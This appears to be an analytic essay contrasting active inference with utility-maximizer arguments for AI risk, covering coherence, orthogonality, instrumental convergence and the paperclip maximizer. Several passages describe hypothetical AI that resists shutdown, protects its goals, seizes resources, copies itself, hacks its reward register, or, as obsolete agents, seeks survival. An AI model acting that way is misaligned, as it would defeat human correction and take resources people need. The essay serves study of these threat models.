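# Active inference researchers' objections to utility-maximizer models of AI risk

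## Two ways of describing an agent that pursues goals

Many of the best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous are about an agent that gives each possible outcome a fixed score and picks the action with the highest expected score. Decision theorists call such an agent a utility maximizer. Proponents conclude that a capable enough utility maximizer would resist any attempt to switch it off and would take resources that people need, unless its scores matched human values very closely.

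Researchers in active inference, a theory of behavior that began in neuroscience, object to the utility-maximizer picture. They hold that an intelligent agent has a model of itself and its surroundings, and acts to keep its observations consistent with that model. If people and animals work this way, and machines could too, then predictions about utility maximizers may not apply to the machines that matter. Most AI alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, still use the maximizer as a working model. The task of keeping a room warm illustrates how each formalism works.

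### Expected utility, reward and goals

Suppose a controller must decide at midnight whether to run a heater until morning. With the heater on, the chance of a warm room at dawn is 90%. With the heater off it is 30%. Give a warm room 10 points and a cold room none. Running the heater then has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and leaving it off has an expected score of 3. A controller that compares the two figures and takes the larger is maximizing expected utility. In general form:

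EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, U(o) is the outcome's score (its utility), and Σ means summing over all possible outcomes.

The scores have meaning only through the choices they reproduce. Doubling them all, or adding a million to each, changes no decision, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The numbers also need not exist anywhere inside the agent. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who thinks it taboo to put a price on a life but saves as many lives as the budget allows. An observer could still find a figure, say $500,000 per life, that fits Robert's decisions. In this sense, a utility function is a compact description of an agent's choices, whatever produces them.

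In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high reward, which is a score computed by the trainers' software. A goal, in the sense that matters for safety, is a state of affairs that the trained system steers toward. Suppose a heating controller receives reward for every hour in which the thermometer reads 20°C. After training, it might steer toward a warm room, toward a thermometer that reads 20°C (which it could achieve by warming only the thermometer), or toward a high reward count by any means available. In an ordinary house, these goals would produce the same behavior, so we couldn't tell from the training record alone which one the controller had acquired.

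The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, made a similar distinction using a chess-playing robot. If the robot's utility function is the number in a memory register that counts its wins, running a small program that increments the register works better than playing chess. That shortcut is worthless if the utility function concerns actual games. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), reserved the term "reward optimizer" for a system that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner argued that policy-gradient training, a widely used family of reinforcement learning methods, should not be expected to produce one. Researchers still disagree, and in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris list the rival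 forecasts that powerful systems will want reward for its own sake, will have a mix of habits reinforced by reward, or will end up with some almost arbitrary long-term goal.

A critic who denies that intelligent agents "maximize reward" could therefore mean several things, and only some of them matter to the argument for AI risk.

### The classic argument for risk

The argument took shape over about fifteen years in texts by Omohundro, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Assembled from its parts, it runs:

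1. A sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because an agent that does not can lose resources and get nothing for them.
2. Most possible utility functions leave out much of what people value, and greater intelligence does not repair the omission.
3. Survival, resources and control over events help to raise the score under almost any utility function.
4. So a very capable agent whose utility function is even somewhat wrong will compete with people for resources and resist their attempts to correct it.

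Alignment researchers call the reasoning behind the opening claim the coherence argument. Yudkowsky introduces it with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. About to receive a mushroom slice, the diner pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then switches for free to onion and again to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and a penny less. No set of scores can represent these circular preferences, and a diner whose preferences did fit a set of scores would have kept the penny. Mathematicians have proved theorems that extend the point to trades among many goods and to gambles. The theorems share the idea that an agent which never follows a plan when another available plan is better in every respect will behave as if it had assigned consistent utilities and probabilities and multiplied them together.

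Omohundro added a reason to expect machines to come closer to this ideal than people have. Competition in markets and in nature creates pressure to correct only the errors that rivals are currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own code also has an incentive to remove weaknesses that nobody has found yet, if the repair doesn't take too many resources.

It is less clear how strong the argument is. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, and claims instead that a machine much cleverer than people will look coherent to them if they can't spot its mistakes. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) is less convinced by a related argument, that a bookmaker can drain money from anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability. Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs if it expects to meet no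 clever bookmakers or has a policy of not betting. Several posts under the *Coherence Arguments* tag on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment theory first appeared, dispute that coherence implies goal-directed behavior at all.

We could not infer an agent's goals from its coherence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because an agent uses the same skill to find means to any end. A superintelligent machine could care only about the digits of pi, or about counting the grains of sand on one Philippine island. The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely, though Bostrom adds that machines with such simple goals would probably be easier to build than machines with human goals.

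Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that a mind with nearly all of human value could still ruin the outcome if it lacked one element. A mind without people's dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might care about the feeling of having made a discovery or found a lover, but not about whether the discovery or the lover was real. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the essay states a conclusion and leaves most of its defense to a large body of other posts. *The problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a broader claim that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, because most states of the world it could aim for have no room for human life.

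Bostrom called the claim about means instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. An agent can pursue these without valuing survival or power for its own sake. If it has a goal that extends into the future, it can usually do more to achieve that goal by continuing to exist. If it lets someone replace its goals, it can predict that its present ones are less likely to be achieved. Omohundro's chess robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so its utility function gives it a reason to prevent that. Omohundro also expected the robot to copy itself onto other machines and to steal.

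In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper the talk was based on, Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims fill out tax returns, for example, because trouble with the authorities would interfere with most of those aims, not because they have a drive to do it. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal to make a promise or threat believable, or delete part of a goal if storing it would use more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth.

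An agent with a modest goal can still have reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to repeatedly check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent will go on checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The midnight controller is in the same position if its score rises with the probability of a warm room at dawn, because spare fuel, a second heater and a guard on the power line would each raise that probability a little. Bostrom is explicit that the argument depends on how hard resources are to acquire. It is strongest for an agent with no rivals of comparable power and with technology that makes further resources very easy to acquire. Agents without such technology, or with equally strong competitors,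 may find expansion not worth the trouble.

The standard illustration of the argument is the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* entry defines the agent's utility as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Such an agent would refuse to change its own utility function, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips, and would seek matter and energy to make more of them. It has no hostility toward people, but they are made of atoms that it could use for something else.

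Yudkowsky has since said that the paperclip story was meant to be about designers who ask for something sensible and a training process that instills something else, though many readers took it as a warning against careless instructions. MIRI's *The Problem* treats the failure in training as more fundamental than careless instructions. It compares training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. This matters for the dispute with active inference because the argument requires a system that pursues some goal persistently and well, but doesn't require anybody to write down a utility function or the trained system to care about its reward.

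### Active inference

Active inference starts from perception. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as a kind of unconscious inference, in which the brain works back from sensations to their likely causes. In the mid-2000s, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues extended this idea to movement, proposing that action optimizes the same objective as perception and learning. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak et al., 2024), which Friston co-authored, traces this history and sets out the theory in its current form.

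Active inference centers on a generative model, a probability distribution P(o, s) over observations o and the hidden states s that cause them. In the room, s is the actual temperature and o is the thermometer reading. The model contains a probability for each temperature and, for each temperature, a probability for each possible reading. These probabilities are enough, in principle, to calculate P(o), the overall probability of the reading that arrives. The quantity −log P(o) is called surprise. It is large when the model gave the observation a low probability, whether or not the agent feels astonished. A person who has been shivering for three hours is no longer amazed by the cold, but the cold can still be improbable under that person's model.

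Surprise is generally hard to calculate, because P(o) is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. The agent therefore works with an approximate belief about the hidden state, Q(s), and with a quantity that it can calculate, the variational free energy:

F = E_Q[ log Q(s) − log P(o, s) ]

E_Q means the average over the belief Q. A little algebra turns this into:

F = D_KL[ Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ] − log P(o)

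D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. P(s | o) is the belief the agent would hold if it applied the rules of probability exactly. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the free energy F is an upper bound on surprise, −log P(o). An agent that keeps free energy low therefore keeps surprise low too. Statisticians call −F the evidence lower bound.

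On this theory, an agent can lower F in two ways, through perception and through action. Suppose the model gives a high probability to 20°C and the thermometer reads 14. In perception, the agent revises its belief Q to represent a cold room, which closes the gap between F and surprise. The surprise remains, because the model gives a reading of 14 a low probability whatever the agent believes about tonight's temperature. The agent can reduce the surprise only by acting to bring the reading closer to what the model predicts, for example by turning on the heater.

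The prediction of 20°C therefore acts as a goal. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), by Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, describes an agent as two linked models. The prediction model gives the states and observations to expect under each course of action. The preference model, or preference distribution, gives the states and observations to expect before any particular action is considered, which the agent treats as what ought to happen. The agent has no separate utility function or reward, although a theorist can convert one theory's formula into the other's by treating the logarithm of a probability in the preference distribution as a utility.

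Free energy scores an observation that has already arrived. Planning needs a score for observations still to come, the expected free energy:

G(a) = D_KL[ P(s | a) ‖ C(s) ] + E[ H[P(o | s)] ]

Here a is a course of action, P(s | a) is the agent's forecast of the resulting states, and C(s) is the preference distribution over states. H is entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution of possible readings from a given state is. E is the average over the forecast states. All of these also depend on what the agent has seen and done so far. The first term is called risk and the second ambiguity. To plan, the agent computes G for each available course of action and bases its next step on those with low scores.

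In the midnight example, suppose the preference distribution gives a warm room 95% and a cold one 5%, and the thermometer is perfectly reliable, so ambiguity is zero. The agent forecasts a 90% chance of a warm room with the heater on and a 30% chance with it off, which gives risks of 0.02 and 1.50 respectively (using natural logarithms). It therefore runs the heater, as the utility maximizer did.

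The two approaches lead to different choices if there is a third option, such as a furnace that is certain to keep the room warm. A utility maximizer always takes the furnace. In the active inference calculation, the furnace's risk is 0.05, slightly worse than that of the heater that fails one night in ten. This is because the forecast has to match the preference distribution and, by this measure, a 100% chance of a warm room is a little further from the preferred 95% than a 90% chance is. The effect depends heavily on how sharp the preference is. If the preference distribution gave a warm room 99.9%, the heater's risk would rise to 0.37, the furnace's would fall to 0.001, and the agent would choose the furnace.

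Ambiguity matters when observations are unreliable. If the thermometer's battery fails in the cold, so that readings in a cold room are no better than a coin toss, leaving the heater off has an ambiguity of 0.49, compared with 0.07 for running it. The agent now has another reason to avoid a cold room, because it could not tell from the readings whether the room was cold. Da Costa and colleagues compare this tendency to looking first under the streetlight for keys lost at night.

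The same score has another reading, which brings out the agent's curiosity:

G(a) ≥ −E[ log C(o) ] − E[ D_KL[ P(s | o, a) ‖ P(s | a) ] ]

The averages are over the observations that the agent forecasts under a, and C(o) is the preference distribution over observations. The first average measures how much the agent prefers those observations, and corresponds to expected utility. The second is how much the agent expects to learn about hidden states. G is therefore low when the sum of the two is high. A utility maximizer also gathers information, but only as a means to higher utility. As Bostrom notes, in the usual formal models, information that will never affect a decision has no value. The midnight controller would check the thermometer if the reading might change what it does with the heater, whereas an active inference agent has some reason to check simply because it is uncertain.

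### Self-evidencing, and the difference between a principle and a recipe

In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability the model gave to the data before they were observed. That probability is P(o), so an agent that keeps its surprise low is also collecting evidence for its own model. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy called this self-evidencing, and Friston took up the term. A living thing's model includes the creature itself. A person's model gives a high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, and moving to a warmer room both confirms the model and helps to keep the person alive. This is why active inference writers often say that an agent gathers evidence for its own existence.

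Two claims of very different strength go by these names. One is the free energy principle, which belongs to statistical physics. It applies to any system with a boundary that persists for a time. The boundary is a layer of sensory and active states, and the system's internal states and the external states influence each other only through it. Under fairly weak assumptions, one can describe the internal states as inferring the external ones, and the system's behavior as minimizing free energy. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues call their starting point a tautology, since a system's most likely behavior must be the behavior that best fits a model of how the system behaves. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* starts with a setup general enough to cover particles in a heat bath as well as people. To single out people, Da Costa and colleagues add the assumption that an agent responds deterministically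 to its environment.

The other claim is that active inference is a recipe for building agents. An engineer writes down a generative model that includes the agent's preferences, and a computer chooses actions by minimizing free energy or expected free energy. The agent's behavior then depends only on the generative model. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues acknowledge that what kind of model to write is an open problem.

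The principle by itself does not weaken the classic argument for AI risk. If it applies to every system that persists, it also applies to a paperclip maximizer while it exists. The recipe does not rule out such a machine either, because an engineer can write a preference distribution that concentrates on worlds full of paperclips. A strong objection needs a further claim, drawn from biology or engineering experience, about which models and preferences intelligent agents actually have.

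## The objection: intelligent agents do not maximize reward

Active inference writers make that further claim in several forms, and they often combine three assertions without distinguishing them: that people and animals do not maximize reward, that engineers should not build AI as a reward maximizer, and, most boldly, that the classic argument for AI risk therefore fails. A reader can accept the first and still expect companies to build maximizers. Someone who advises companies against building them may do so because they think the classic argument is right.

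### Natural agents do not maximize reward

The claim about nature took shape around a simulated car. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, took up the mountain-car problem, a standard test for reinforcement learning. A car has to park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum, so a system that only ever moves toward its goal will never get there. Reinforcement learning usually handles such detours with a value function V, which assigns to every state s the total reward an agent can expect from there on:

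V(s) = r(s) + max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, s′ is the next state, and max_a means the agent takes the best available action. A position high on the wrong slope has a high value because it leads to the parking spot. Computing V for every state can take a great deal of work, and Friston and colleagues wanted to show that an agent could manage without it.

The researchers first built a practice landscape with extra forces that carried the car along the right path, backward and then up to the parking spot. For sixteen trials the car's own controls stayed off, and the agent only learned to predict how the car would move. Then the researchers removed the extra forces and switched the controls on. The agent still expected to travel backward and then up the hill, and it acted to reduce the difference between that expectation and what it sensed. The car reversed,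 gathered speed, climbed, and used a little force to stay at the top. A simulated wind hardly disturbed it. The agent never received a reward or computed the value of a state.

Friston and colleagues used the same simulation to suggest an explanation of motivation that doesn't rely on reward. They lowered the agent's confidence in its expectations about movement without changing the expectations themselves. Before the change, the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed to climb the hill. With less confidence it kept moving around at the bottom, and with less still it stopped trying to climb. The researchers compared this to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease. They proposed that dopamine, which neuroscientists usually link to errors in predicting reward, may instead signal how precise a prediction is. A simulation can show that this explanation is possible,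 but it can't show that brains work this way.

The car still had a goal. The researchers chose the parking spot, then tuned the practice landscape until a car left in it would spend most of its time there. They acknowledge that this target distribution encodes an implicit cost function. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, which covers the same problem, gives the agent an explicit cost function but no value function. So these results are about how an agent gets to its goal. A car that expects to be at the top of the hill, and acts until it is, may be just as persistent as one that collects a reward for arriving.

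Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, also objected that theories of reward are circular, because they say that optimal behavior maximizes value but define value as whatever optimal behavior maximizes. Such a theory can't explain where values come from, and it would be hard to write down a reward that explains why somebody is reading a scientific paper. Friston and colleagues answer that value is evidence for the agent's own model, so a valuable observation is an unsurprising one. The reader expects the next lines of text to reduce uncertainty about what the authors will say, and moves their eyes to make that happen. Learning shapes these expectations by adjusting the model over a lifetime, and natural selection may do the same for whole models over generations.

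The complaint is fair against anyone who uses utility maximization to explain why a creature wants what it wants. It does less damage to the classic argument for AI risk, which mostly uses utility as a summary of choices, as Yudkowsky did with the hospital administrator. Such a summary can support predictions about an agent's next choice even if nobody knows where its preferences came from. Friston and colleagues also did not set out to refute the theory of optimal control, the branch of engineering that works with cost functions. They wrote that their purpose was to "accommodate optimal control within the larger framework of active inference", and argued that prior beliefs can specify any optimal policy. If so, active inference can describe an agent that behaves exactly like a reward maximizer.

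The philosopher Alex Kiefer draws a sharper line between living things and maximizers. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that a cost function, even one copied from biology, is only half of what moves an animal. The other half is entropy. The free energy formula can be rearranged to show both:

F = E_Q[ −log P(o, s) ] − H[ Q(s) ]

The average on the left, which physicists would call an energy, is low when the agent's beliefs agree with its model. H[Q(s)] is the entropy of those beliefs, and higher entropy lowers F. An agent that minimizes free energy therefore keeps its beliefs as spread out as its model and observations allow. Kiefer treats the energy as a set of constraints that act as a reward, and entropy as the source of exploration, curiosity and change. He compares this to a fire, where someone can arrange the kindling and logs but the fire itself does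 the burning.

Kiefer's main evidence is that living things revise their own drives. People change their habits, take up meditation in order to want different things, and can lastingly weaken even an innate fear. Kiefer contrasts animals and people with conventional artificial agents, agreeing with Bostrom that such agents would judge any change to their goals by the goals they already have. But Kiefer grants that even in animals and people, one can always describe the pursuit of a specific goal as satisfying a preference, since a person who starts to meditate probably hopes for some benefit. The examples suggest that human goals are unusually open to revision, but they don't rule out describing each decision as maximizing something.

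### Engineers should not build AI to maximize reward

The advice to engineers comes mainly from *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper that Friston, Ramstead and colleagues published in 2022 and revised in January 2024. All twenty authors, including Kiefer, list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that sells active inference systems and would gain if developers took the advice.

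Friston and colleagues object that reinforcement learning has a system maximize "some arbitrary state-dependent reward". They think an intelligent system should bring about the observations characteristic of the kind of thing it is, and so keep itself in existence. Its preferences are its generative model's estimates, for every outcome, of how likely it is that "this would happen to me". Some are precise, such as not being eaten or embarrassed, while others are loose, such as liking coffee in the morning but not minding tea.

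A heating agent with two preferences shows what precision does. Suppose its preferences are bell curves, one centered on 20°C with a standard deviation of 1, and the other on 30 decibels of noise with a standard deviation of 5. If each plan's outcome is certain, the penalty for each observation is half the square of its distance from the preferred value, measured in standard deviations. A loud heater that gives 20°C and 50 decibels has a penalty of 0 + 8 = 8. A quieter one that gives 19°C and 35 decibels has a penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the agent chooses the quieter heater. Now suppose the noise preference is much less precise, with a standard deviation of 100. The loud heater's penalty falls to 0.02, while the quieter one's is still about 0.5. The agent now chooses the loud heater, and would do so even at nearly 130 decibels, which is painful to human ears.

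Friston and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, in its Bayesian form, as an extreme version of this second case. The agent has one very precise preference, for an outcome called reward, and hardly any preference about anything else. They want AI research to move from this "monothematic" problem to a "multiple-constraint-satisfaction problem", in which the agent looks for a state that is acceptable on many counts at once. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for an acceptable option satisficing. Friston and colleagues equate this kind of satisficing with self-evidencing, because an agent that stays within all of its preferred ranges also confirms its model of itself.

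So far, the white paper's criticism of narrow objectives matches the classic argument. The agent that will deafen the household to gain one degree has scores that leave out something people care about, which is the defect Yudkowsky described in *Value is Fragile*. But an engineer could also add a noise term to a utility function, so the improvement comes from having more preferences, not from calling them beliefs. Having many preferences also doesn't guarantee that they include the right ones. In the white paper, an agent's preferences define what kind of thing it is, and nothing in that definition requires them to include human welfare. The heating agent that "settled" for 19°C still chose the plan with the lowest total penalty.

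The white paper also departs from the classic picture of superintelligence. Friston and colleagues complain that researchers and the media imagine a single system resembling a very clever human. In nature, they argue, intelligent things are almost always made of parts that are themselves somewhat intelligent. A brain is made of neurons, and a school of fish can follow differences in light that no single fish can sense. They ask the reader to imagine being locked in a dark room with a large animal. One person feeling around will eventually work out that it is an elephant. Six people who call out what they feel will work it out much faster, provided they share the concepts of a trunk, a leg and a tail.

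Friston and colleagues expect superintelligence to emerge in a similar way, from a network in which people and machines exchange beliefs and share parts of their generative models. They argue that the network must protect individuality, both on moral grounds and because its design needs members with different experiences. Its connections would also have to be sparse, because the theory defines a thing partly by what it is not connected to. In the interview *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*, Friston called dense connectivity "the killer". The white paper's timetable allowed one year to reach the stage its authors equate with artificial general intelligence, and eight years for the planetary network.

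If superintelligence did arrive as a network of comparable agents, that would weaken the classic argument, since Bostrom thought the case for unlimited resource acquisition was strongest for an agent without rivals. But Friston and colleagues support their forecast mainly with analogies from biology. Although these show that collective intelligence is common, they don't rule out a developer building a single dominant system first.

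In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, also recommends active inference. Wen cites the paperclip maximizer as an example of a system whose faulty goals might become apparent only after it starts to behave badly. To address this, Wen proposes writing an agent's generative model in plain English. A large language model would write and update sentences about how the world produces observations, how actions change the world, what the agent prefers, and what it believes at the start of a task. People could read and correct the preferences. Many such agents would form a hierarchy, with human values at the top and each level passing preferences to the one below.

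Wen also expects these agents to learn when to stop. In one example, an agent puts a puzzle aside after 15 minutes and a million tokens (units of text that a language model processes) and moves on to the next. Bostrom's machine, by contrast, would keep counting its 32 paperclips. But Wen has not tested this architecture. He proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and concedes that a system may not become transparent just because its beliefs are in English. A written statement of an agent's preferences is useful to a supervisor only if it controls what the agent does.

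Kiefer thinks that a new objective, even one based on free energy, would not be enough to give a digital agent motivation of its own. Digital computers work by suppressing random fluctuations in their hardware, so that a stored 1 stays a 1. In Kiefer's account, physical variation in a brain is itself variation in belief, and it can influence what the animal does. Kiefer compares a digital agent to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends on the shape of the letters and would be the same if light bulbs replaced the flames. By this standard, an active inference program on an ordinary computer has no more motivation of its own than a reinforcement learning program does. Only machines that use physical noise in their computing could have such motivation, and Kiefer advises great caution about building complex ones.

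### The argument for AI risk therefore fails

Friston and colleagues never make this claim in their 2022 white paper. When they discuss ethics, they treat alignment as a matter of agents taking one another's perspective, and say that this probably requires avoiding some undesirable outcomes, including networks that settle into predator-prey relations. They add that their approach does not remove the dangers of biased data or abuses of power, and that society will probably need new regulations. They call their design "a responsible and desirable path". One might hope that a superintelligence built this way would not behave like Bostrom's, but that hope would not extend to systems that other developers train with rewards.

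Tim Scarfe, who hosts the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, comes much closer to stating the claim outright in the essay *Agentialism and the Free Energy Principle*. Scarfe suggests that goals are an "instrumental fiction" that people use to make sense of behavior. For example, unrelated animals have repeatedly evolved into crab-like forms, which can look planned although nobody planned it. Scarfe argues that intelligence and goals emerge from the same physical processes and are probably entangled in complicated ways, whereas Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats them as separate. If Scarfe is right, it may be impossible to build a superintelligence with a goal as simple as making paperclips.

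This is the most direct challenge to the classic argument in the active inference debate, but it leaves much open. If intelligence and goals are entangled, some combinations of them are ruled out, but the remaining ones may still be unsafe. Assuming that a system has goals can also help predict its behavior, even if the goals are a fiction. Someone playing a chess program does well to assume that it wants to win, however it works inside. Scarfe also observes that working active inference software seems to plan explicitly toward explicit goals, much as reinforcement learning software does. Some theorists have also added goals to the theory. A passage from the active inference literature, quoted in the forum post *Refinement of active inference agency ontology*, extends the basic account of planning with "intended endpoints or goals".

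Kiefer accepts only part of the classic argument. Because today's AI systems lack the motivation of living things, Kiefer doubts that they will spontaneously become successful schemers. Kiefer's more immediate worry is that people will trust systems that only appear to be coherent agents and that then behave unpredictably in new situations. Yet Kiefer also expects a capable reinforcement learning agent to use any available means to raise its reward, and to do so more as it becomes more intelligent. Kiefer writes that a powerful text predictor could in theory learn to take over resources so that it received only easily predicted inputs, and adds in a footnote that "in polite circles, this is called 'active inference'."

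The joke identifies a real difficulty for anyone who thinks that a different objective disposes of the risk. A system can make its observations fit its model by controlling where the observations come from. Kiefer's leading example of lifelike motivation, a measure known as empowerment, points the same way. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions A and the states S that follow:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

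H(S) is high when many different states are possible, and H(S | A) is low when the agent's action determines which one occurs. An agent that maximizes the difference seeks situations in which it can reliably produce many different results. Kiefer values this measure because it explains how an agent can explore without an assigned goal, and he notes that one version of active inference amounts to empowerment with preferences added. Omohundro and Bostrom would recognize maximizing it as seeking control for its own sake.

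Wen proposes active inference as the safer design but does not think the argument fails. Wen predicts that instrumental convergence will appear in active inference agents too, as they compete under evolutionary pressure. They may hoard useful observations, form coalitions, build reputations to bargain for resources, and act to preserve themselves. Wen hopes that preferences written in English and records that people can audit will limit this behavior, and asks researchers to watch for survival strategies in obsolete agents due to be phased out.

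## How self-evidencing agents are expected to behave

Active inference writers expect their agents to be curious and cautious, to ask questions before acting, and to eventually share a model of the world with the agents around them. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues state these predictions most fully in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, deriving most of them from expected free energy, a score that combines distance from preferred outcomes with remaining uncertainty. They call their treatment conceptual and say the field is far from putting it into practice beyond toy examples.

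The simulations relevant to the predictions are also small, and there seems to be no test at scale. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues cite AXIOM, a program that learned to play arcade games within 10,000 steps, as a sign of progress. But AXIOM's results show how fast such an agent learns, not how it would treat people.

### Curiosity

An active inference agent values information for its own sake, which gives it a reason to explore. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues expect it to explore most in unfamiliar surroundings. Once the agent has learned enough to make good forecasts, its preferences have more influence on what it does.

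Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues illustrate curiosity with a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. One of the two top arms pays $1,000 for each step the agent spends there and the other costs $1,000 per step, but it doesn't know which is which. A colored cue in the bottom arm shows which one pays. In their account, the active inference agent always reads the cue and then collects $1,000. A reward maximizer calculates an expected reward of $0 everywhere and picks its first move at random, so a quarter of the time it stays in the middle and learns nothing.

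This comparison scores only one move at a time, which is unfair to the maximizer. A maximizer that planned both moves together would never stay in the middle, because finding out where the money is raises its expected total from $0 to $1,000. The two kinds of agent would differ clearly only where the information had no practical use.

Engineers can also make reinforcement learners more exploratory. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) tested an active inference agent against two such learners in a version of FrozenLake, a game about crossing an icy grid without falling into a hole. One learner used Q-learning, a standard method, and explored by sometimes acting at random. The other represented its uncertainty about how the game worked and explored by acting on one plausible model at a time. The active inference agent resembled the second learner more than the first.

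Curiosity does not limit the methods an agent uses to find things out. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues observe that an agent can use what it learns about others to cooperate or to compete. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for gaining information may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, because it learns more from them than from standing still. They trained one agent on this reward in a video game in which monsters approach a stationary shooter. The agent turned until a monster was close and then kept watching it.

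### Caution

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues argue that expected free energy promotes cautious behavior through its risk term, which compares the agent's forecast with its preferences:

Risk = Σ P(s | a) × ln( P(s | a) / C(s) )

An outcome s adds a large penalty to a plan if the plan makes s fairly likely but the preferred probability of s, C(s), is tiny. An outcome the plan will never produce adds nothing, however much the agent would have liked it. So the agent tends to avoid outcomes with low preferred probability, even if that means giving up some good ones.

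Suppose the preference distribution gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million, and a plan has a 1% chance of causing it. The catastrophe then adds this much to the plan's risk:

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) ≈ 0.092

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. Whether 0.092 nats is enough to stop the agent depends on its other preferences. Suppose its preference distribution gives 95% to finishing a job and almost all of the remaining 5% to leaving it unfinished. The dangerous plan finishes the job 95% of the time, leaves it unfinished 4% of the time and causes the catastrophe 1% of the time, for a total risk of 0.083. A harmless plan that finishes the job 80% of the time has a higher risk, 0.140, so the agent chooses the dangerous plan.

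If the designer had set the preferred probability of catastrophe at one in a billion instead of one in a million, the dangerous plan's risk would have been 0.152, and the agent would have chosen the harmless plan. Because of the logarithm, making the preferred probability a thousand times smaller raises the catastrophe's penalty only from 0.092 to 0.161. A preferred probability of zero would make the penalty infinite for every plan with any chance of catastrophe, so the agent could not tell a remote danger from a near-certain one.

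The agent takes no special care to avoid a harm that nobody listed. Suppose its model has no category for the catastrophe, and the job counts as finished when the catastrophe happens. The agent now forecasts a 96% chance that the job gets finished and a 4% chance that it doesn't. The dangerous plan's risk falls to about 0.001, so the agent rates the plan as almost perfect.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues also use their maze to illustrate caution. They describe a third agent, which maximizes reward plus information gain and is as willing to try a top arm as to read the cue. It ends with $2,000, $1,000 or $0, each with a probability of one third, while the active inference agent always ends with $1,000. They attribute the difference to the risk term, but the preferences they list would not produce it. Those preferences in effect give the winning arm a log probability of +1,000, the losing arm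 −1,000 and everywhere else zero. Visiting a top arm without reading the cue therefore has an average log probability of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 0, the same as visiting the cue. The agent is equally uncertain about where the money is either way, so the two visits have equal risk. The agent would avoid the top arms only if its designer gave the loss more weight than the gain.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward maximizer would behave exactly like their active inference agent if its designer reduced the reward at the middle location by a dollar and changed the loss from −1,000 to −1,001. They object that nobody can say whether −1,001 or −1,005 is right, and that tuning rewards by hand can lead to unexpected behavior in complex environments. But the designer of an active inference agent has the same problem when choosing between a probability of one in a million and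 one in a billion for the agent's preferences. Wen calls the minimization of surprise a form of "natural" risk aversion and contrasts it with reward maximizers that act unsafely in pursuit of a badly specified reward. That contrast is weakened because someone has to specify the active inference agent's preferences too.

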